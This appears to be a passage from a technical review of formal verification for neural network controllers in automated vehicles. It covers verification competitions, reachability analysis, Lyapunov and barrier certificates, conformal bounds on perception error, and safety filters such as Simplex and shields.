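Researchers have compared verification tools in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with seven tools and 25 sets of problems. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

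The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95%. It proved the property in 1,493 of these and found a counterexample in the other 1,082, so a network in a solved problem may still be unsafe. Its share falls to 92% without one set of 1,080 problems about small sentence classifiers, all of which it solved.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Size alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for the largest network, an image classifier, but only 125 of 200 for two image networks that had about 70,000 parameters and a more complicated structure. It solved 171 of 220 problems in another set, whose designers had rewritten networks to be harder to verify without changing what they compute.

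Four sets are close to control:

| Set | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| LinearizeNN | Controls a taxiing aircraft from artificial camera images | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| cersyve | Certifies the safety of simple control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
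| LSNC-ReLU | Stabilises a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |

Verification tools have become much faster on the ACAS Xu set. When researchers first verified these networks, the problems took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The racing policy of Czechmanowski and colleagues, with two layers of 256 units, is between ACAS Xu and LinearizeNN in size, so its size alone should not prevent verification. It has many more inputs than either, which could make it harder to verify over wide input ranges.

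The tools also sometimes give wrong results. One set contained 50 false properties with counterexamples that are hard to find with standard searches. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but NeuralSAT reported proofs of 12 and CORA reported proofs of 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter condition than the car needs, and can check for bugs by running a second, independent tool.

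Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again in a larger round, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%). The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 with no wrong results, although its team built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The 2026 round also introduced a set of 50 problems on adaptive cruise control, for which the organisers had not yet received a description of the network or its properties. α,β-CROWN solved all 50, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Two other tools each found 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to more than 50, the tools produced both a proof and a counterexample for at least one property. None of these tools lost points, presumably because the rules accepted counterexamples that missed the exact condition by up to 0.0001. That margin is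 negligible for a braking command, but the conflicting results show that a property that only just holds is hard to verify.

### A parking agent

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied the verifier Marabou, which combines SMT solving with linear programming, to a learned policy that parks a simulated Audi e-tron. The policy succeeds in 96% of attempts. Five times a second, it receives the last five scans from a 61-beam lidar and some signals from the car, and sets the throttle, brake, steering and direction of travel.

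The team picked three moments from successful parking runs when a wrong move could have caused a collision. For each moment, they defined two dangerous kinds of command. In one scene, with a car on either side of the parking space, these were strong acceleration to the left and to the right. In another, with a car behind, these were reversing with low to medium throttle and with high throttle. Marabou returned UNSAT for all six, so the policy did not issue any of these commands.

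Bellotti and colleagues checked one recorded input at a time instead of a range, so their result is much weaker than it sounds. Running the network once on an input shows its output without a verifier. They leave input ranges to future work. They give no computing times, and times for single inputs would be of little use for estimating how long it takes to check a range.

The definitions of danger also have a gap. The two reversing checks cover throttle settings from 0.05 to 0.5 and from 0.75 upwards, so a policy that reversed towards the car behind at a setting of 0.6 would pass both.

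The team then added random noise to the lidar readings and repeated each check 1,000 times. With one type of noise, the policy accelerated hard to the left in 11% of cases. These are test results, but a sound and complete verifier would return SAT for any range containing the readings that led to this dangerous command. At higher noise levels the policy often kept the car still, which the team say would give the system time to ask the driver to take over.

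### From one response to a sequence

Suppose a verifier has proved that a network always brakes when the gap is under 10 m. In the MPC example, the car approaching a stationary lorry at 20 m/s needed 40 m to stop. If the network starts braking at 10 m, that car hits the lorry at 17 m/s (62 km/h). The network meets the proved condition for every input, but the condition does not require it to brake early enough.

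A sequence of sensible commands can also go wrong. For example, a pure pursuit car can weave because its steering responds too late. Checking the formula alone would not reveal this, because the delay is in the car.

A better condition can carry over from one command to the next. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) gives one for cruise control. Let p be the gap, v the rate at which it changes (negative when it is closing), a the relative acceleration that the controller commands, B the relative braking rate and T the time until the next command. The main requirement is

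2B(p + Tv + ½T²a) > (v + Ta)²

The left side of the inequality contains the gap at the end of the step, and the right side contains the closing speed then. If the inequality holds, full braking will still be enough to prevent a collision when the next command is due. A second condition covers gaps that stop shrinking partway through the step. Full braking is always allowed. If every command follows these rules and the initial gap is large enough, the cars never collide in the model.

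For the same car and lorry, with B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the rule allows the car to hold its speed at a gap of 43 m, because 10 × 41 = 410 is more than 20² = 400. At a gap of 41 m, the car has to brake, because 10 × 39 = 390 is less than 400. A verifier can check that a network follows this rule for every gap and speed in a range. The proof that the vehicles never collide then holds only if the equations describe their motion accurately and their brakes work as assumed.

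Such a rule is harder to find for steering through a bend among other vehicles. The alternative is closed-loop reachability, which tracks the car and the network together over many steps. So far it has often been applied to small networks, such as the one in the cruise-control benchmark in *Closing the Loop* (2026), which has five layers of 20 units.

### Describing the inputs

When the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and gap, it is easy to set a range for each one, but the box formed by these ranges also includes combinations that can't occur. For the parking policy, a box over five lidar scans would include cases in which a parked car jumps two metres between scans. A verifier may then return a counterexample that no real car will meet, and engineers have to decide whether they can safely ignore it.

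The problem is much worse with camera images because nobody has a formula for the set of realistic images. Researchers usually take one photograph instead and allow every pixel to change slightly. Nearly all of the images in the resulting set contain faint random specks, and the set excludes the same street at dusk or in the rain. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples within such sets for 43 of 45 traffic-sign problems, and no tool proved either of the other two. These results do not measure how often the networks would misread a real sign.

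Another set of problems in the competition used images derived from small camera movements, which are physically meaningful. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100, but the movements were only about a hundredth of a millimetre, the distance a car at 20 m/s travels in half a microsecond.

LinearizeNN avoids pixel ranges by placing a second network, an image generator, in front of the controller. The generator produces a picture of the taxiway from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier only has to cover a range of those four numbers, so the table above lists the controller with four inputs even though it takes images. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce within that range, but not conditions it cannot produce, which might include low sun on a wet surface.

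## Can the car and the network together be proved to stay out of danger?

Closed-loop reachability is the most direct way to prove that a car with a network controller stays out of danger. Like Le and colleagues' MPC proofs, it computes an over-approximation of the reachable set, which is a region containing every state the car can reach from a given set of starting states. If this region never touches a wall, the car can't hit one from those starting states, as long as the model of the car and its sensors is right.

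For each control period, the computer repeats two steps:

1. It bounds the commands that the network can give anywhere in the current set, using the methods for bounding a network alone.
2. It works out every state the car can reach during the period under those commands. The states at the end of the period become the new current set.

Both steps produce sets that are too large, and each round starts from the previous round's oversized set. At ten commands a second, a seven-second run takes 70 rounds. If each round makes the set 5% too wide, the final set is about 30 times too wide.

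### Why simple bounds explode

Let x be a car's offset from its path and u the correction it makes in one step, so that the next offset is x′ = x + u. The controller commands u = −0.5x, which halves the offset at each step. A car that starts anywhere between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of the path after ten steps.

With intervals, if x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and their sum lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The computed set grows by half, although the true set shrinks by half. Because the program stores x and u as separate ranges, it doesn't record how u depends on x. The calculation therefore allows for a car at x = 1 that steers 0.5 further away from the path, when the controller would steer that car 0.5 towards it. After ten steps, the computed offset can be as large as about 58.

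Splitting the starting range into smaller pieces helps only for a while. With a thousand pieces, the error after ten steps falls to about 0.06, but after 70 steps each piece has grown by a factor of two trillion.

### Taylor models and zonotopes

The Taylor models that Le and colleagues used preserve the link between x and u, because their polynomials express every quantity in terms of the starting state. Let z be the starting offset, anywhere between −1 and 1. Then x = z and u = −0.5z, so x′ = z − 0.5z = 0.5z. The offset halves at each step, and after ten steps it is z/1024.

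A real network is not exactly linear. Suppose its command is always within 0.01 of −0.5x. After one step, the offset is 0.5z + e, where e lies between −0.01 and 0.01. A basic Taylor model stores e as a plain interval, so the bound on e still grows by half in each step, plus another 0.01.

A zonotope gives each new error its own symbol. The offset is 0.5z + 0.01z₁ after one step and 0.25z + 0.005z₁ + 0.01z₂ after two, where z₁ and z₂ also range from −1 to 1. The controller now halves the old errors along with the rest of the offset.

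| Method | Largest offset after ten steps |
|---|---|
| True worst case | 0.021 |
| Intervals | 58.8 |
| Taylor model with a plain error interval | 1.13 |
| Zonotope | 0.021 |

In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Unlike an upright box, it can tilt and stretch with the car's motion. But the list of symbols grows with every step, so programs merge the small ones from time to time, which makes the enclosure somewhat looser. A zonotope also has flat sides, while the sines and cosines in a turning car's equations make the true set curved. Taylor models can approximate the curve with higher powers of z, and they keep the leftover interval small by shrink wrapping, which Le and colleagues adapted for their MPC proof. Some tools combine the two ideas in polynomial zonotopes, which multiply the symbols together.

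The link can also get lost where the two steps meet. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes how earlier tools turned the Taylor model into a box before bounding the network. Shen and Chou's tool passes the linear terms through. For a swarm of six simulated quadrotors with 72 state variables, it computed two seconds of flight in 0.2 s. The position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated flights. On longer flights of a single quadrotor with a network controller, 42% of the computed sets became infinite, and splitting the starting set only reduced this to 24%.

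### The corridor car

Ivanov and colleagues studied a harder problem than most, because their network steers using lidar distances instead of the car's position and speed. At every step of the seven-second drive down the corridor, the computer has to calculate which distances each lidar ray could return from every position and heading in the current set.

Two features of lidar make this difficult. When a ray runs nearly parallel to a wall, a small change in the car's heading changes the reading a lot. With a wall 0.75 m away, a ray at 80 degrees from the perpendicular returns 4.3 m and one at 81 degrees returns 4.8 m, so one degree of uncertainty in the heading adds half a metre of uncertainty to the reading. Near the corner, a ray may hit one wall from some positions in the set and a different wall from others. The computer must then follow both cases separately, and the number of cases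 can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

The team used Verisig, which converts the network into the same kind of equations that describe the car's motion and passes the whole system to a Taylor-model program. They cut the 20 cm starting strip into pieces 0.5 cm wide and analysed each one separately. When that failed, they tried pieces of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm.

The researchers trained twelve networks with 21 rays and proved ten of them safe. The average times per piece imply roughly 50 to 470 hours of processor time per network, spread over an 80-core machine. With 41 rays, they proved one small network safe for 98 of its 100 pieces and stopped the runs on the other two after 24 hours. The tool could not verify a larger network with 41 rays or either network with 61 rays, and the real lidar unit has 1,081 rays.

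Bounding the network's outputs took only about 10% of the verification time for the smaller networks and under 20% for the larger ones, and the rest went to the car's motion and the lidar. Faster network verifiers would therefore have helped much less than a simpler model of the lidar.

### What the proofs predicted on the real car

The team then tested each of the twelve networks in the real corridor, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. They had trained six with DDPG, a reinforcement learning method for continuous commands such as steering angles, and six with TD3, a more stable successor that uses two critics. The three networks in each row of the table differ only in the randomness of their training.

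| Method and units per layer | Proved safe? | Safe runs of ten, covered | Safe runs of ten, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | yes, yes, no | 9, 9, 10 | 0, 2, 8 |
| DDPG, 128 | yes, yes, no | 10, 7, 9 | 8, 4, 0 |
| TD3, 64 | yes, yes, yes | 8, 10, 10 | 9, 9, 9 |
| TD3, 128 | yes, yes, yes | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 5, 9 |

In both DDPG rows, repeating the same training changed the verification result. A proof therefore applies to only one set of weights, and engineers who retrain a network have to verify it again.

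In the covered corridor, the ten networks with a safety proof hit a wall in 10 of 100 runs, although the proof rules out coming within 0.3 m of one. Some lidar faults remained after the covering. The two networks without a proof were safe in 19 of 20 runs, slightly better than the proved ones, so the table doesn't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that the verification result is strongly correlated with safe driving in this corridor. The covered runs instead show that the model was fairly accurate there.

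With the surfaces uncovered, the proved networks were safe in 64 of 100 runs and the others in 8 of 20, but the training method, rather than the proof, predicted the outcome. The proved group included all the TD3 networks, which were safe in 50 of 60 runs. Among the DDPG networks, those with a proof were safe in 14 of 40 runs (35%) and those without in 8 of 20 (40%).

A simple simulation also predicted the failures. The team took four of the verified networks and deleted five rays at random near the turn to imitate the faults they had recorded. The simulated cars were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car, the same four networks were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. The team could reproduce the fault, but with the methods they had, they could not train a network to withstand it.

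### The tools in 2026

Researchers compare tools for closed-loop verification each year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition with shared problems and hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for neural network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. The table lists the problems closest to driving and two others that show the tools' limits.

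| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car, 5 s | 6 | 5 of 20 units | four tools, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Simple car driving to a goal, 10 s | 4 | 1 of 500 | three tools, in 7 to 11 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, 6 s, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 | two tools, in 135 and 412 s |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | four tools, in 2 to 33 s |
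| Quadrotor rising to a set height, 5 s | 12 | 3 of 64 | two tools, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Spacecraft approaching a dock, 40 s | 4 | 2 of 256 | none |

As in the corridor study, the guarantee covers every run from the starting set, but only in the model and for a limited time. The cruise-control problem covers one manoeuvre, in which the car ahead brakes at about 2 m/s². The following car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s and the car ahead at 32 to 32.2 m/s, with a gap of 79 to 100 m. Covering both speeds from 0 to 35 m/s in steps of 0.2 m/s would take 30,625 such verification runs. At the times in the table, these would take between one hour and 27 hours in total, which a manufacturer could easily manage. Some would fail because a car that starts too fast and too close can't avoid a collision.

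None of the 12 problems includes a lidar or a camera. The networks receive the state directly, so the comparison leaves out sensing, which took most of the work in the corridor study and failed in the real corridor.

The docking problem has the network closest in size to the racing policy of Czechmanowski and colleagues. Both networks have two layers of 256 units and were trained by reinforcement learning. The spacecraft's equations of motion are linear and much simpler than a car's. Even so, only one tool produced a proof, and only after its team had halved the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, which limits speed by a nonlinear function of distance.

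Frequent commands also make a proof harder. In one problem, a network balances a pole on a cart by issuing a new command every 0.02 s, or 500 in ten seconds, a rate similar to that of many driving controllers. Only one tool completed a proof, and it did so after shrinking the starting range to 40% of its width in every dimension.

How a team models the timing can change the result. In another problem, a network has half a second to bring a tilted pendulum to within one radian (57 degrees) of upright, and must then keep it there for another half-second. Three tools proved that the network does this. The fourth, immrax, can only model the network as updating its command continuously, and in that model the pendulum reached the required range too late.

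Progress has slowed on this set of problems. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) reported speed-ups of up to tenfold over the previous year. In 2026, the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although one of them cut the time for its longest proof from 40 minutes to 14.

Judging by the robot rows, changing how a network is trained can speed up the proof more than using a better tool. The two robot networks have the same size and task, but one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. With the tool CORA, the proof took 2.3 s for the set-trained network and 412 s for the ordinary one. Shen and Chou get a similar effect by adding a penalty for large reachable sets to the training objective, which slightly reduces accuracy.

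### Certificates without a time limit

A reachability proof covers only a fixed time horizon. A proof based on a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity from the MPC stability proof, has no such limit, because the function must decrease at every step. For textbook MPC, the cost of the best plan serves as the Lyapunov function. A network controller doesn't come with one, so researchers train a second network, V, to serve as the function and then verify it.

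Li and colleagues explain how to do this with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the network competitions. Let g(x) be the state one step after x, with the network steering. Choose a box B around the target state and a level ρ. The verifier has to show that every x in B with V(x) < ρ satisfies two conditions:

- g(x) is still in B
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for a fixed κ between 0 and 1

V must also be zero at the target and positive everywhere else. From any state with V below ρ, the next state is in the box and has a lower V, so the same argument applies at every later step. With κ = 0.1 and ten steps a second, V falls to about 0.5% of its starting value in five seconds. In the offset example, V = x² works with κ = 0.75, because halving x divides V by four.

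The verifier needs to check only one step, so over-approximation errors don't accumulate over successive steps. It treats the car's equations, the controller and V as one large formula and splits the box until the bounds are tight enough. The certificate also holds under limited disturbances. If a gust can raise V by at most ν in one step, the car stays inside the region as long as ν ≤ κρ.

Finding V is the hard part. A common method is to train V and the controller together on sample states, use the verifier to search for a counterexample, add it to the samples and train again. Li and colleagues prefer certified training, which includes the verifier's bound in the training objective. For a planar quadrotor, which has six state variables, the resulting model was five times faster to verify.

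Like any stability proof, a Lyapunov certificate needs a target state, such as zero offset and zero heading error in lane keeping. A barrier function h needs no target state. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge, and the verifier shows that h never falls faster than αh per second for some constant α. At the edge, h = 0, so h cannot fall any further and the car cannot leave the safe region.

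If the car approaching a stationary lorry can brake at 5 m/s², h can be the gap minus the stopping distance, v²/10. With α = 1 and a speed of 20 m/s, the network may hold the car's speed at a gap of 60 m, must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 50 m, and must brake fully at 40 m. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies a logic-based form of proof to highway driving.

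### Working backwards from the failure

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backward in time from a crash to find every state that could lead to it. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) used it in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* for vehicles whose estimates of their own position are wrong. Lin et al. assume that the controller acts on x + e instead of the true state x, where the error e can take any value within stated limits and change at every moment.

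Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, negative once the vehicle has failed. The method computes W(x, t), the smallest distance that can occur between time t and the end of the horizon if the errors are as harmful as possible. In small time steps,

W(x, t) = min( l(x), the lowest W(x′, t + Δt) over all errors e )

where x′ is the state that follows x when the controller sees x + e. The computer fills in a grid of states for the final moment, where W = l, and then steps backwards. A state is safe if its W at the start is positive.

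The test case is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s along a runway 20 m wide. A camera network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading, and a simple formula with two gains turns these estimates into steering. The model has three state variables, and a graphics processor computed 20 seconds of taxiing on a grid of about a million points in under two seconds. From its starting position, the aircraft was safe for any estimation errors within limits that covered 99.68% of the errors in a set of test images. With limits that covered 99.7%, it was no longer safe with the same gains, but it was safe with some other gains.

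Their other example is a rover that drives among obstacles in the dark at 1 m/s, with a position error that grows by 10 cm every second. As a check, they simulated 10,000 runs from every point on the grid, with random errors. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the backward calculation had found, because random errors mostly cancel out and a crash may happen only when they are all in the same direction.

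Set-based tools can also work backwards, but their estimates are looser. In a simplified version of the rover problem, the region that the tool NNV marked unsafe was 1.9 times as large for a half-second horizon and 3.2 times as large for a 2.5-second horizon.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points, the six in the cruise-control problem need a trillion, and the quadrotor's twelve need 10²⁴. The method therefore suits small models such as the kinematic bicycle, but adding tyre slip or traffic soon makes the grid too large to compute.

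### Networks that copy an optimiser

Verifying an MPC controller that runs its search while driving takes a lot of computing time, as Le and colleagues' measurements show. A network trained to reproduce MPC's commands needs no search, so engineers can put the network in the car and verify it instead.

The simple car in the ARCH-COMP table has a network of this kind. Its starting positions form a square that is still small, about half a percent as wide as the distance to the goal, but three tools needed only about ten seconds to prove that the car reaches the goal from all of them, with a small random disturbance to its acceleration. The proof does not show that the original MPC is safe, only the network that copies it. The MPC's recursive feasibility does not carry over to the network either, because a slightly wrong command can break a constraint that the MPC would have met.

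Lin, Pinto and Bansal verified both an MPC and its neural network copy on the rover. They had stored the MPC's commands in a table over a grid of states, so they could look up its full range of commands for any position error. For the network, they bounded this range with α,β-CROWN, which took about 30 minutes. The unsafe region was larger for the network at every horizon. Imperfect copying and loose bounds account for the difference, but the experiment does not separate their effects. For a system small enough to tabulate, the table was the better controller to verify. A network copy makes more sense when the MPC has too many state variables for a table.

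The team also used the result to decide when to switch on the rover's headlights during a drive. Switching them on resets the rover's position error but uses energy. The team worked out how long the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state, using the same kind of calculation, and turned the lights on just before that time ran out. The lights had to come on slightly earlier with the network than with the MPC.

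### Cameras and statistical bounds

The 99.68% in the taxiing proof is a rate per image. At ten images a second, a 20-second run uses 200 images. If the errors were independent, 47% of runs would contain at least one error beyond the limit. One such error would not necessarily take the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer cover that run.

Conformal prediction can limit the perception error over a whole run without a formula for what the camera sees. In its basic form, engineers record the largest error in each of, say, 1,500 runs and sort these errors from smallest to largest. The largest error in a new run under the same conditions is equally likely to land at any of the 1,501 possible ranks, so it is no greater than the 1,426th number on the list with a probability of at least 95%. A reachability tool can then treat that number as a hard limit, and the sets it computes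 contain the whole run with the same probability.

A single limit has to cover the largest errors, so it is looser than necessary where errors are small. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the states into regions, gives each region its own limit, and splits the permitted 5% chance of error among them. The paper gives reflected lidar rays as an example of an error that depends on where the car is.

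The camera example is Mountain Car, a standard toy problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It has two state variables, and a run lasts 90 steps. One network estimates the car's position from a 400 by 600 pixel image, and a second, smaller network with two layers of 16 units controls the car. With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% narrower in total than with the best existing method, which varies the limit over time. In 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within the limits 95.2% of the time. The proof took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the existing method, because a set that straddles two regions has to be followed in both.

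The team also verified a one-tenth-scale racing car, using the equations of motion from the corridor study. In this car, a network interprets the lidar, but a PID controller, a classical feedback law, steers. The sets were again smaller than those from the older method.

A 95% guarantee is far too weak for a road car, even though a perception error beyond the limit does not always cause a crash. With n recorded runs, the method can support a probability of at most n/(n + 1), so lowering the chance of exceeding the limit to one in a million takes 999,999 runs. These must all come from the conditions in which the car will drive. Geng and colleagues trained their camera network on sharp images and then recorded its errors on blurred ones, so their limits hold for that blur. Limits recorded on sharp images would not have been guaranteed to hold for blurred ones.

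## Can a classical layer around a learned policy make the whole safe?

A reachability proof for a network can take days of computing, and engineers must repeat it whenever they retrain the network. They can avoid most of this work by leaving the network unverified and placing a small classical layer, a safety filter, between it and the car. The filter checks each command and replaces any that could lead to danger. If engineers can prove that the filter keeps the car safe whatever the network commands, they don't have to redo the proof when the network's weights change.

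*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still prevent a crash. The difficulty is working out the last moment when the instructor can do so.

### A braking rule

Suppose a car drives at speed v towards a stationary lorry, and its network outputs an acceleration command a every T seconds. The brakes can always slow the car at a rate of at least b.

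The filter can use the cruise-control condition that a verifier can check on a network, under which full braking must still be enough when the next command is due. Solved for the gap, it reads:

gap ≥ v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vT)

The first term is the stopping distance from the current speed, and the rest is the extra distance needed if the car accelerates for one more period. With v = 20 m/s, b = 6 m/s², a = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the rule requires a gap of 33.33 + 2.68 = 36.01 m. The network may accelerate at 2 m/s² when the gap is larger than this, and the filter brakes when it is smaller. The same induction as in the MPC proof guarantees that braking is then enough.

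On a wet road, b might be only 3 m/s². The rule then requires a gap of 66.67 + 3.35 = 70.02 m. If the filter still uses the dry-road value, it lets the car accelerate at a gap of 36.01 m. A tenth of a second later the car is doing 20.2 m/s with 34 m left, and it hits the lorry at 14.3 m/s (51 km/h) despite full braking. The collision happens because the value of b is wrong, even though the proof and the software are correct.

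An engineer could use 3 m/s² everywhere, but that would nearly double the gap on dry roads. *SL1-Simplex* (2020) instead has the backup controller update its model of the vehicle when conditions change, and switches controllers according to how uncertain the model has become. That helps once the car has gathered data on the new surface. But a car has to use some of the available grip to measure it, and it has little time to do so if the ice is just before the lorry.

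### Switches, shields and filters

The oldest design is the Simplex architecture, which switches between two complete controllers. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system runs. A high-performance controller, now often a learned policy, normally drives. A monitor hands control to a simple, verified backup controller if the next command would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the backup is not guaranteed to keep the system safe (*Neural Simplex Architecture*, 2019).

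A shield removes unsafe actions and lets the policy choose among the rest. This suits policies that rank a short list of actions, because the policy's second choice may be safe when its first is not.

A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. It applies the barrier condition from the network certificates to each command while the car drives. For the lorry, h is again the gap minus the stopping distance, v²/(2b). If the car accelerates at u, the gap shrinks at v and the stopping distance grows at vu/b, so the rule that h may fall by at most αh per second becomes

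u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

The filter sends the car the permitted command closest to the policy's. If the filter can change only the acceleration, it sends the smaller of the policy's command and the limit. If it can also change the steering, it solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the closest safe pair of commands.

The table shows the acceleration, in m/s², that each design sends to a car travelling at 20 m/s. The policy ranks accelerating at 2 m/s² first, holding speed second and full braking last. Here b is 6 m/s², and the barrier filter uses α = 1 per second.

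| Gap to the lorry | Switch | Shield | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 m | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 40 m | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| 36 m | −6 | 0 | −5.2 |
| 35 m | −6 | −6 | −5.5 |

The switch intervenes last and then brakes as hard as it can. The shield allows the car to hold its speed at a gap of 36 m, since this needs only 35.33 m. The barrier filter intervenes much earlier and brakes more smoothly, so passengers would probably prefer it, but it overrules the policy at gaps where the policy's command was still safe. With α = 10 per second, it would let the car accelerate at 2 m/s² down to a gap of 36 m, almost exactly like the switch. The barrier condition also assumes that the command changes continuously, but a real filter holds each command for a period, so it needs an extra margin.

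The formula for h was easy to find because the car only had to stop in a straight line. Engineers may have no such formula for a car braking in a bend between other vehicles. In that case, a predictive filter solves an MPC problem that minimizes its change to the policy's command. Every plan must satisfy the constraints and end in a terminal set. If the solver finds no valid plan in time, the car keeps following the previous one. The guarantee therefore has the same weak points as any MPC guarantee, including its dependence on the size of the disturbances and on checking the solver's output.

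Model predictive shielding replaces the optimisation with a simulation. The software simulates the policy's command for one step, then the backup controller until the car reaches a state in which it can remain safe. For the lorry, this takes about 34 steps of full braking. If the simulated car stops in time, the real car carries out the policy's command. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

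A single simulation covers only one combination of brakes, tyres and starting position. To cover a range of them, the software has to compute a reachable set for the backup manoeuvre while the car is driving. The software in the 2022 study with the driving-instructor comparison uses this method to decide when to switch to the backup.

### Proving the rule and training inside it

The algebra of the braking rule is short, but a proof for traffic must also handle a car ahead that can speed up or slow down at any time. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for such proofs. It describes programs that alternate between a computer's decisions and a vehicle's continuous motion. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of the program α.

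A simple example is a toy car at a position p > 0 that sets its velocity v at least once every T seconds. Its controller may choose any v for which p + Tv > 0. Then p stays positive until the next decision and, by induction, forever. The proof covers every controller that obeys the condition, including a neural network that nobody has inspected. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof, and the ModelPlex method turns such a condition into a formula that the car's computer can evaluate before each command.

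Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used this to build a shield that also works during training. Their method, Justified Speculative Control, has two monitors. One checks whether the car's last movement agreed with the model. If it did, the learner may choose only actions that the other monitor accepts. Otherwise, it may choose any action, on the grounds that the restrictions came from a model that has just proved wrong.

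They tested it on a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which the following car can brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed. The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected future reward for each action in each state. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the resulting policies from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable:

| Training | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
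|---|---|---|---|
| With the shield | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without the shield | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The shield prevented every crash, as the theorem predicts, but the shielded car fell behind and lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting states. These figures contradict the paper's text, according to which the shielded learner fell behind less often than the ordinary one. The shielded learner did follow the car ahead steadily from more states than the ordinary one, though only from 3.7% of them. A shield removes dangerous actions but gives the learner no information about which of the remaining ones are useful, and this learner was very weak.

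Fulton and Platzer then deliberately violated the model's assumptions by randomly moving the cars two units closer together. When the chance of such a move was 5%, the shielded policy crashed from five starting states after 100,000 training steps. In a separate comparison, crashes rose from 3 at a 5% chance to 18 at 25% and 41 at 50%. Rewarding the learner for returning to states that the model describes cut the crashes to 2, 16 and 34. The safety guarantee no longer held, but the policy still crashed far less than the ordinary one.

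Lifting the restrictions when the model fails is a questionable choice for a road car. On an unexpectedly slippery road, it would give the policy more freedom just when the car needs more distance to stop. A Simplex design can switch to its backup controller instead, although the proof for that controller may rest on the same model that failed.

### The highway study

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the same logic to a published case study of highway driving. Two cars share a straight lane, and the network chooses between braking, idling and accelerating. Because the car ahead is also moving, the braking rule compares where the two cars would stop in the worst case, when the car ahead brakes as hard as any car can and the following car achieves only its guaranteed minimum braking.

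Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s², and the follower can brake at 6 m/s² or more. The car ahead needs at least 25 m to stop. If the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.1 s and then brakes, it needs at most about 36 m, so it may accelerate if the gap between the bumpers is more than 11 m. KeYmaera X checked each proof in less than two minutes. The proofs hold for trips of any length, and for reaction times and braking rates that vary within their limits.

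The simulator did not match the written specification, under which the "brake" action always slows the car. In the simulator's supplied configuration, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s. Proofs about the specification could not apply to the networks supplied with the case study, so the team trained a new one whose actions matched the specification.

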